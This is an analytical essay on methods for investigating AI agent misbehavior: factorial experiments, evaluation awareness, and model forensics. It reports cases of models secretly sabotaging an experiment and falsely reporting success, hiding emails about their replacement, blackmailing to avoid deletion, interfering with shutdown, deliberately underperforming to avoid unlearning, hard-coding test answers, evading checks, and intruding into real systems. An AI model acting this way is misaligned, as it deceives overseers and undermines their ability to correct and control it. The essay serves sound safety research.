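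The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash fit this pattern, since inserted arithmetic errors didn't lower their accuracy. But grade-school problems are too easy to show what such models do at the limit of their ability, and the errors were in a solution supplied to them rather than in their own reasoning. A developer with access to a leading model's private reasoning could run Jia and Mu's test on problems the model solves only about half the time, and could add the missing control by paraphrasing the same step.

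## Varying many features of an agent's situation at once

Most of the tests described so far change one feature and observe the result. This works well when the tester already suspects a particular cause, but an agent's situation can contain many features that might each explain its behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helps to run a research project at an AI company. Gemini has objected to an experiment on another model's capacity for introspection, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In one run, Gemini planted a file of zeros that kept the experiment from having any effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs.

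Concern for the other model's welfare would explain this, but so would the restriction on its posts or the system prompt's description of Gemini as the project's real technical lead. Gemini may also have been acting out a role, since it wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Every run used the same story, so repeating it could not separate these explanations.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals people did not intend, for relying on anecdotes and lacking proper control conditions. It compares this research to attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement and then failed.

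Removing one feature from a striking scenario can also mislead. Lynch and colleagues found theirs by searching for failures and adjusting the details, as researchers usually must when failures are rare. Suppose a tester keeps rewriting a scenario that includes a threat to the agent until the agent misbehaves, then removes the threat. The agent will probably misbehave less often even if the threat had no effect, because the tester chose wording that produced misbehavior with the threat in place, and some of that misbehavior happened by chance. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is the largest attempt so far to avoid this problem.

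### Odds ratios

A factorial experiment varies several features independently, so that every value of one can appear with every value of the others. Suppose the shop's refund agent also sorts the manager's email and hides whatever it considers unimportant. In half the runs, one email recommends replacing the agent; in the rest, it recommends replacing another program. Separately, half the runs include an instruction to ask the manager when in doubt. The table shows how often the agent hides the email.

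| | Email is about another program | Email is about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction to ask** | 25% | 50% |
| **Instruction to ask** | 10% | 25% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). Without the instruction, the odds that the agent hides the email are 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, when the email is about another program, and 0.5/0.5, or 1, when it is about the agent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 3. With the instruction, the odds are 1/9 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is again 3. But the ratio of the rates is 2 without the instruction and 2.5 with it.

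A single odds ratio therefore describes the effect in both rows, but real data may not fit this pattern. If the bottom right figure were 50%, the odds ratio in that row would be 9, and the instruction would not protect an email about the agent itself. Statisticians call it an interaction when one feature's effect depends on another. A tester who started from the top left cell and changed one feature at a time would miss this one because they would never test the bottom right cell.

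For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the rate and roughly doubles the odds. A rise from 96% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds, though the rate hardly changes. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% seems more important than one from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 percentage points. But readers easily mistake odds ratios for ratios of rates. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That holds for a rate of 5%, which rises to 7.3%, but a rate of 50% rises only to 60%. In the study, average rates in different environments ranged from about 5% to 51%.

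### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated workplaces, some of them variations on the same story. In each, an AI system can engage in what they call unsanctioned behavior, which means acting on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide one recommending that the company stop using it. A spam filter can mark a security alert about an AI system as spam. A reviewer can recommend releasing copies of itself after seeing evidence that the copies cheated on tests. Another language model, GPT-5, judged each run against a description of the specific unsanctioned act.

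The researchers varied 12 factors. Six of these, which they called strategic, affect whether the act would make sense for an agent with its own goals. The idea comes from the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents with almost any goal will seek certain things, such as their own survival, because those things help them achieve that goal.

| Factor | Group | What the researchers varied | Share of runs |
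|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Present in 89% |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether the people's aims conflict with the AI's | Present in 75% |
| Threat | Strategic | Replacement of the AI, another threat, or none | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether people will review its actions | Review in 25% |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the act would achieve its purpose | Effective in 85% |
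| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can read its chain of thought | Private in 82% |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Other | Whether to avoid acts people wouldn't want | Given in 15% |
| Independence instruction | Other | Whether to act alone or consult people | Act alone in 70% |
| Reasoning instruction | Other | How to think about the task | Plan or strategize in 60% |
| Filler | Other | How much irrelevant material there is | More in 80% |
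| Date | Other | Eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 | Equal shares |
| Reasoning tag | Other | Eight labels for marking off the reasoning | Equal shares |

The values of these factors can combine in about 7.4 million ways, too many to test. For each run, the researchers drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others. They favored values they expected to produce more unsanctioned behavior, because their early versions usually produced none. They still had to adjust the environments to produce this behavior, but they tested the adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This reduces the problem of circular analysis but doesn't remove it, because the favored combinations still had more influence on which adjustments they kept.

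They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before collecting the data, they published their research questions and most of the analysis they planned. The analysis uses the formula

log( p/(1 − p) ) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior and b is a starting level for each combination of model and environment. The term c₁(F₁) is the amount that the chosen value of the first factor adds to the log-odds, and so on for the others. If switching a factor on raises the log-odds by 0.405, its odds ratio is e^0.405, or 1.5.

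The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each number in the formula and narrows the range as data come in. The range for each effect starts out centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that never misbehaves provides almost no information about what would make it misbehave, so the estimates for it stay close to where they started. GPT-5's 678 cases of unsanctioned action, for instance, all came from one of the 11 environments. For this reason, the researchers left six models out of their main comparison.

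The formula has no terms for interactions. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a few, such as whether efficacy matters more when the AI has a goal, and found nothing significant. They did not look much further, partly because interactions are harder to estimate.

### Half of what the factors explain

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how well the formula fits the data with the strategic factors only (A), the others only (B), all twelve (C) and none (D). The strategic share is

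½ [ (A − D) + (C − B) ] / (C − D).

The strategic share is the average of the improvements in fit from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last, divided by the improvement from all twelve factors. If the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100, then adding the strategic factors last improves it by 100 − 50 = 50 units. The strategic share is therefore (60 + 50)/200, or 55%.

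The strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models compared. This is a share of only the variation that the 12 factors explain, so UK AISI's description of it as roughly half of all changes in behavior is too broad. For a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers ran the same prompts 30 times to estimate how much of the variation any formula could explain. Their formula explained about half of that on average, even when it included extra details specific to each environment, and often much less with only the 12 factors.

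Among the strategic factors, goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest effects, with odds ratios near 1.5. When either factor had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. This consistency is better evidence than the average effect size, because a quirk of one scenario wouldn't reappear in the others. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a second factorial study, also found that giving agents an explicit long-term goal had the strongest effect, but it included only scenarios in which some agent had already schemed when given such a goal.

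The effects of threats were less consistent, and those of oversight and efficacy were weaker. The small effect of efficacy is surprising if models act strategically, since hiding a message achieves nothing when its sender will meet the recipient that afternoon. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that concern for consequences does not strongly drive this behavior. They add that their edits to efficacy were often subtle, so the models may not have noticed them.

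Of the non-strategic factors, the instructions against misaligned acts and the instructions about independence had large effects in the expected direction. The reasoning tags had very small effects, except for "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which had a small effect on the most capable models. Earlier published tests of AI misbehavior often used this tag, so models may have learned to associate it with such tests.

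### The trend with capability

The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability. The strategic share showed no clear trend across the groups, but the more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this added sensitivity came from one environment, in which a manager tells the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't send it when there was one.

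In one such run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the manager that the company's leaders had already approved the purchase. It asked whether he wanted to talk to his colleague first or have the email sent as requested. The judge counted this as unsanctioned because the model hadn't sent the email. A careful human assistant might well have asked the same question, although in the scenario the matter is urgent and the manager is busy.

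Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the unsanctioned act might be well meant or result from a misunderstanding. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the two more capable groups, and the strategic share of those groups fell. So the only trend that suggested capable models were becoming more strategic depends heavily on whether asking a question counts as disobedience.

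### What the strategic factors measure

UK AISI acknowledges that the even split between the two groups also depends on which factors the researchers picked. Leaving out the instructions against misaligned acts, for example, would raise the strategic share. The split depends too on how often each value appears, because a feature that is nearly always present explains little variation, however strong its effect. If the goal instruction had appeared in half the runs instead of 89%, the same effect would have explained about two and a half times as much variation.

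Järviniemi and colleagues describe the line between strategic and non-strategic factors as a judgment call. Goal instructions are a difficult case. One tells the AI to put practical outcomes ahead of abstract principles and to support decisions that maximize business value, so an agent that then holds back an email about ethics may be obeying its prompt too literally. An agent that was only following instructions would respond to the goal instructions, which count as strategic, and also to the instructions against misaligned acts, which don't. UK AISI says the results support the claim that earlier striking cases were partly signs of genuine misalignment. That seems too strong, and the paper avoids calling the behavior misaligned because other explanations often fit.

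The division also differs from the one between relevant and irrelevant edits. A request not to do what people would disapprove of is a good reason to act differently, but it is in the same group as the date. Human review is a strategic factor, even though a well-behaved agent would do the same thing with or without it. The even split therefore doesn't mean that the models' behavior was divided equally between following reasons and following habits. The effects of individual factors are more useful for that question. Strong responses to the instructions and weak ones to the tags are what one would hope for in a system that tracks relevant considerations.

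A strategic factor can also change an agent's behavior without any strategic reasoning, by drawing attention to an option. UK AISI raises this possibility for goal conflict. Several paragraphs about a dispute over the company's direction make a message about that dispute stand out, which may make the assistant more likely to do something unusual with it. Goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs, while efficacy might depend on one line in a calendar, so the factors with more text had an advantage in drawing attention. To control for this, an edit could describe an equally long dispute between the company and a supplier. The study did include threats to a different AI system, which would be a good control for threats to the agent, but it grouped them with milder threats to the agent itself.

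### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It complicates these experiments because an edit can change a model's behavior partly by changing whether the situation looks real. Suppose a goal conflict doubles the rate at which an agent hides a message, from 10% to 20%, when the agent believes the situation is real. When it suspects a test, it hides the message only 2% of the time, with or without the conflict. If the conflict also raises the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test from 10% to 40%, the overall rate of hiding rises from 9.2% to 12.8%, an increase of about two fifths instead of a doubling.

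Assigning the conflict at random doesn't solve this, because the conflict itself causes the suspicion. Discarding the runs in which the agent is suspicious may not solve it either, because more runs, and perhaps different kinds of runs, would be discarded when the conflict is present. The remaining runs with and without the conflict would then no longer be comparable.

In the UK study, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least considered the possibility that it was being tested in almost half of the runs checked, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of this by at most a factor of two, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. Suspicion could also make a model look worse. In one run, Haiku recognized a test and refused to take part, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned because the model had failed to report a security alert. The study's data provided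 no strong evidence on how suspicion affected behavior in general.

Other experiments directly changed whether models suspected they were being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing models' awareness of a test made covert harmful behavior more common, and that adding it made such behavior less common. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task that measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that called the task part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior greatly reduced the bias. These results are good evidence that models can behave differently when they believe they are being tested, though a model might also read the added sentence as a request to be careful.

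According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its chain of thought described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Treating every mention of a test as the same factor would average these opposite tendencies together.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is an unreliable check for the problem when there are few runs. Lynch and colleagues made this comparison for Gemini's secret sabotage, which occurred in 7 of the 12 runs where Gemini mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 23, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

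Larger samples wouldn't fully fix this comparison, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The gap between tests and ordinary use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that unspoken awareness can affect behavior, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

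Models' activations seem to contain information that their replies leave out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The activations may partly reflect the prompts' topic and style, because test questions differ from ordinary chat in many ways.

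Suppressing awareness of testing inside the model causes a different problem, because the edit can also change the model's behavior directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fixed the activity of 5,000 neurons that respond to thoughts about being tested. This almost eliminated mentions of testing, and in one model, QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals of harmful requests. But the missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of that reduction, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal.

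A safer approach is to make the scenarios more convincing, but realistic detail alone may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in scenarios about misbehaving agents, awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions about how to think from the system prompt eliminated this awareness. The UK study varied such instructions as one of its 12 factors. Some of them told the model to analyze its situation, which could prompt it to wonder whether the situation was real.

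Testers can also measure how well a model distinguishes their scenarios from real use, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* for simulations of research work at an AI company. If the model can't tell them apart even when asked directly, suspicion of being tested is less likely to explain the results. If it can, the tester could add a statement about whether the situation is a test as a thirteenth factor and see whether the effects of the other twelve change.

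## Investigating why an agent did something worrying

A factorial experiment shows how features of a situation affect behavior on average, but a developer may need to explain a single event. Suppose an AI company finds that its coding agent has deleted code that monitors the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate such events, points out that the right response depends on why the agent did it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

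The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It counts a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. Since nobody can reliably read what a model knows from its internals, investigators have to infer it from what the model writes and does.

### Reading first, then editing

In *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the investigator first reads the chain of thought for possible explanations, then edits the agent's environment in a way that should change its behavior if one explanation is right but not if its rival is. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful, because it only has to suggest explanations. Karvonen and colleagues automated a similar procedure in CHIVE, mostly for ordinary chatbot replies.

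Suppose the shop's refund agent writes that the disk is nearly full, then deletes the log of its own decisions. It may have been making room, or it may have been hiding a wrong refund recorded in the log. A larger disk should stop the deletions only if the agent was making room, and removing the wrong refund from the log should stop them only if it was hiding the refund. Testing both changes is better than testing one, because an agent that becomes more cautious after any change would delete the log less often after either.

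*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviors that it says had benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack its instructions, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. In 86% of runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals.

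The list can't show how often worrying behavior is benign, because the post selected cases that had turned out to be benign. That label is also too generous for some of them. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps to finish tasks because it gave more weight to completing the user's goal than to the risk. If it knew the user wouldn't approve, this behavior meets the post's own definition of misalignment.

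One of the ten cases involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a variant of a METR task, Kimi had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at math problems in general. Kimi received a set of problems for checking its progress, and it often wrote their answers into its solution. This practice, called hard-coding, raises the score on those problems without making GPT-3.5 any better at math.

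Kimi might have been cheating knowingly, or it might not have noticed that it was defeating the purpose of the task. The investigators made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of hard-coding. Kimi then stopped hard-coding, and they concluded that it had done so out of poor judgment.

A model that hadn't noticed the problem would stop once it had to think about the problem. But a model that was cheating knowingly might also stop, because it would now have to admit the cheating or lie about it in writing. It could also infer from the question that the user objects to hard-coding. Both explanations therefore predict the same change, which is what the procedure is supposed to avoid. A tester could separate them better by telling Kimi that nobody will read its notes and adding a control in which it writes about an unrelated risk.

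### A shortcut in a coding task

*Model Incrimination* uses six simulated environments in which models do something worrying. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one of them in more detail, a simple programming job for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi has to set up a type checker, a tool that finds places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, and then save its work to the project. The project already contains many type errors, and the checker blocks the save until someone fixes them. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a way to save its work without fixing them all, which the prompt didn't allow. Its chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

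The investigators first asked whether Kimi was avoiding effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate of shortcuts did fall smoothly as they removed errors. However, a confused model might behave the same way, since it is easier to believe that the user wanted five errors fixed than five hundred. To check for confusion, they described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should happen. It never recommended leaving the errors alone.

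That second result is less decisive than it looks, because Kimi K2 Thinking can judge its own conduct differently from a description of the same conduct. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated several similar cases in the MATS research training program, asked the model about runs in which it had read a secret answer from a file. It called this legitimate about 80% of the time when asked in the first person, but never when asked in the third person. So a correct third-person answer doesn't show what Kimi considered allowed during the task.

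The investigators then asked whether Kimi knew that it was going against the user's wishes. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. Only a broad review would find the shortcut. A model with something to hide should choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but Kimi never showed this pattern.

They concluded that the laziness was real but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that Kimi might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong. Giving the same choice to a model trained to hide its shortcuts would make the null result more informative. If that model chose the narrow review and Kimi didn't, that would at least show that the test can detect concealment.

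### Several motives at once

An agent can also have more than one reason for what it does. Aditya and Gerson asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to watch an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email. The investigators call this whistleblowing and edited the files and instructions to find out what caused it.

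| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No sentence saying that the workflow is automated and rarely checked | 51% |
| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review includes a legal assessment | 56% |
| A warning would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| The review contains nothing worrying | 0% |

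The change from people to vehicles clearly mattered, but the smaller differences are less certain. The original version produced warnings in 65% of its runs, 70 in total, so it probably had a little over 100 runs. If the other versions had about as many, each difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and a fall of 9 or 11 points could easily be due to chance.

Combining several edits brought the rate down to about 3% and revealed an interaction that single edits could not show. Moving the company to Sweden by itself lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, an odds ratio of about 1.3. But when the investigators had already removed several other reasons for a warning, including the suggestion that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%, an odds ratio of 7.6. The formula in the UK factorial study left out interactions of this kind.

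Kimi's own explanations suggested a different ranking. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in every whistleblowing run and ethical concerns in 84% of them. Yet removing the surveillance of people lowered the whistleblowing rate by 30 percentage points, while removing the risk to investors lowered it by only 11. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kimi may not have believed a statement that investors faced no risk.

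Changing the recipient gives better evidence that investors mattered. Kimi added a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board and 56% of those to a possible buyer, but only 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that it added the warnings mainly to protect people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The low rate for landlords is weak evidence for this, since few people would expect an email to a landlord to discuss the company's clients. The low rate for the regulator is stronger evidence, because a regulator could act on the warning but has no money at stake.

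### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known disagreement about an agent's motives concerns models that interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and continued the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

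Interference rates depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction. One early version asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down", and stronger, clearer versions usually reduced interference. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers usually want models to treat the system prompt as more authoritative than the user's message.

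Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also advised Aditya and Gerson, then examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. Its chain of thought suggested that it saw the math problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the models had resolved the conflict badly, without any drive to preserve themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the case among its benign explanations.

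Critics answered that an instruction can override a motive without showing that the motive was absent. A child who stops eating biscuits when a parent forbids it may still want them. Suppose a wish to keep running adds 1 to the log-odds of interference, raising the rate from 27% to 50%. If the new instruction lowers the log-odds by 6, the rate becomes about 0.09% without the wish and 0.25% with it. A tester who ran the new prompt 100 times would probably see no interference in either case, so that result wouldn't show whether the wish existed.

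Rajamanoharan and Nanda got better evidence on this from another test. They removed the conflict by asking models to shut themselves down in the middle of a task, and the models always complied. A model with a strong wish to keep running should have resisted then too. This is good evidence that those models don't have a strong drive for self-preservation, but they could still have a strong drive to finish tasks, which would also be worrying in an agent with more important work than arithmetic.

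Palisade replied that ambiguity can't fully explain the interference, because some models, including Grok 4 and o3, continued to interfere after it clarified the instructions. The two results for o3 don't contradict each other, since the teams used different wording. Palisade also found that models interfered more often when it told them in the prompt that they would never run again. That statement doesn't make the instruction to allow shutdown less clear, so the increase is hard to explain as confusion. But the statement makes the scene more dramatic, and a model might then act out a familiar story about an AI that fears death.

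Both sides accept that the models interfered with shutdown under the original wording, and that clearly stating which instruction takes priority reduces interference. Palisade doesn't claim to have proved that models want to survive, and it says researchers lack a robust explanation of the behavior. Neither result would justify relying on a model to allow its own shutdown when a user's instructions are vague, as they often are.

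### The dispute over o3

Investigators who try enough edits will almost always find one that removes a behavior. A dispute over o3 shows how serious this weakness can be. Aditya and Gerson adapted an earlier test in which a model taking an arithmetic exam finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, its developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the document attached the consequences to low scores instead, only 5 of 432 runs scored below 50%, so inability doesn't explain the underperformance.

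R1's chain of thought often showed uncertainty about whether the user wanted a low score. Aditya and Gerson therefore made two sets of edits to clear this up without telling the model to do its best. One removed an opening line about whether the model could be deployed, labelled the consequences as a note for developers, and made the document longer. The other moved the consequences to a record of past changes, with a note that they still applied but that the developers hadn't wanted the model to see them. With these edits, R1's rate of underperformance fell to as little as 4.2% and o3's to zero. Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all the underperformance in both models.

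Aditya and Gerson also tried a simpler edit, adding a sentence that said the aim was an accurate picture of the model's "maximum mathematical capabilities". R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In some of them it acknowledged the sentence, then argued that it had to get half the answers wrong to be deployed. They treat the edit as having failed to remove the confusion, but a model that wanted to be deployed would reason in much the same way. If investigators discount every edit that doesn't change the behavior, no result could count against their explanation.

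The sharpest criticism came from a researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study of o3. That study varied the consequences of a high score and found that o3 underperformed when a high score would affect its deployment or abilities, but not when it would affect something else. A model that was merely confused about what the user wanted should have underperformed in the other cases too. The study claimed only that avoiding these consequences explained some of the behavior.

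The investigators first replied that the deployment cases were special because the prompt began by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a consequence about deployment would therefore make a high score seem to conflict with the user's aim. The critic then produced results from prompts without that opening line, with 200 runs of each version. Many still produced significant underperformance when the consequences concerned deployment or unlearning, but none did with the control consequences. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection.

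They also defended their edits against the broader charge that some edit can always remove a behavior. They had designed the edits only to address confusion and excluded any instruction not to underperform. They had also developed the edits on R1 and applied them unchanged to o3, so they hadn't searched through dozens of edits until one stopped o3 from underperforming. This answers part of the charge well. If one irrelevant edit in ten happens to remove a behavior, trying 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that does, compared with 10% for a single edit chosen in advance.

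Choosing the edit in advance doesn't ensure that it affects only confusion, however. A longer document makes the consequences less prominent, and a record of past changes makes them look out of date. Either could weaken a wish to avoid the consequences as well as remove a misunderstanding. How much the result should count depends on a ratio:

P(behavior stops | confusion) / P(behavior stops | wish to avoid the consequences).

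If the edits would stop a confused model 90% of the time and a model avoiding the consequences 10% of the time, their success multiplies the odds that the model was confused by 9. If they would stop a model avoiding the consequences 60% of the time, their success multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The critic expected suitable edits to also stop a model that researchers had trained to underperform. Nobody in the dispute had measured this for these edits, so the probability that they would stop a model avoiding the consequences remained a guess.

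Testers could measure it by running the same edits on models whose motives they already know. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a similar test of the whole method, using two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. An investigator would have to write a report that incriminates the first and clears the second. This would also show whether the method can detect bad intent, which can't be learned from a series of investigations that all end in benign explanations.

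The investigators later conceded that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly and should have discussed the earlier evidence or left o3 out. They had never treated their work on o3 as a full investigation, and they couldn't read its full chain of thought. They remained confident about R1. Both sides urged caution before concluding that a model is misaligned or that it is only confused.

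### Whether to look for a hidden motive

Some people think it is a mistake to search for a motive, because a model has no settled aim for each experiment to partly reveal. They think the context brings out one pattern of reasoning or another, so the useful questions are which pattern an environment brings out and how easily an edit replaces it. Their view draws on a proposal from Anthropic that a model's behavior comes from selecting among many possible characters.

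Several of Aditya and Gerson's results fit this view well. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 took an easy math test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy said it had replaced the original, harder questions so that nobody could use the results to develop autonomous weapons. The form at the end had a question about whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently with it.

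Aditya and Gerson took this as evidence of a desire for consistency. They checked whether R1 just trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions. When they had R1 repeatedly rewrite sentences about the earlier copy as it reasoned, the rate of concealment fell to 33.0%. But according to the note, the copy had also reported nothing suspicious on its own form. An employee might have had no such form to fill in, so changing the note's source could also have removed an example for R1 to follow.

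The consistency depended on the note's last line, "I hope you understand why I did this". R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the investigators deleted that line or replaced it with one that invited R1 to make its own decision. A strong, general desire for consistency should have been less sensitive to a change in one sentence.

In the task with the secret answer, cheating also depended on how the reasoning began. The model had to find a number between 1 and 1,024 by asking 15 questions, and each reply of "higher" or "lower" was wrong 30% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading the number from a file in 76.8% of runs. In one test, it cheated in 65.3% of runs that continued from one opening paragraph and 37.7% of runs that continued from another. Kimi K2.5 normally cheated in 6 of 99 runs, but it cheated in 25 of 29 when it continued from the first paragraph of a run in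 which it had cheated. Cheating was more common in runs that began by discussing the rules and the grading instead of the problem.

This task also gave the model little chance of succeeding honestly. In one run, Kimi worked out that it would need about 84 questions to find the number reliably. Submitting a guess would have been honest, but it would probably have failed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* itself advises investigators to avoid tasks where the bad action is the only plausible way to succeed.

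Looking only at context has the advantage of staying close to what the experiments measure. A shop that wants to know when its refund agent will misbehave may not care whether the agent has a motive. But the shop also has to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested, and a list of past results doesn't show which of them a new situation resembles. The hypothesis that the agent avoids effort gives the shop a prediction for a new task, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

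The two views differ less if a motive is only a useful summary of behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behavior across many contexts. It credits the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey with much of its discussion of whether models have coherent motives. For example, one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents a negative judgment of it.

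To choose between the views in each case, an investigator could set aside some combinations of conditions, use the supposed motive to predict the model's behavior in them, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than ones based on the most similar tested case. Aditya and Gerson suggest testing their understanding on unseen combinations of who tampered with the exam and why. They expect to do poorly with DeepSeek V3.2, which was more willing to cover for either the earlier copy or the employee depending on the reason for the tampering. If the motive doesn't improve the predictions, claiming that it exists adds little.

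### Intrusions in 2026

The claims about Kimi, R1 and o3 rest largely on reruns with edits, but real incidents are harder to rerun. The investigator needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model imitate those services, though this might make the situation look less real to the agent.

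In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations. In one case, a model said it believed it was in a simulation, despite evidence to the contrary. We can't tell from the transcript whether the stated belief led to the intrusion or served as an excuse for it.

Anthropic assessed these incidents but could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time, and it suggests that newer training environments are responsible. But those models differ in many ways besides their training environments, so the decline is better evidence about whether the problem is shrinking than about why a particular model broke in.

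Biased reasoning is also hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. A model that concludes that nothing is real may not know, in the ordinary sense, that it is causing harm. But if it reaches that conclusion because doing so lets it finish the task, calling the result an honest mistake seems too kind. The critic in the o3 dispute had a similar worry, that models often convince themselves that the user wanted what they were going to do anyway.

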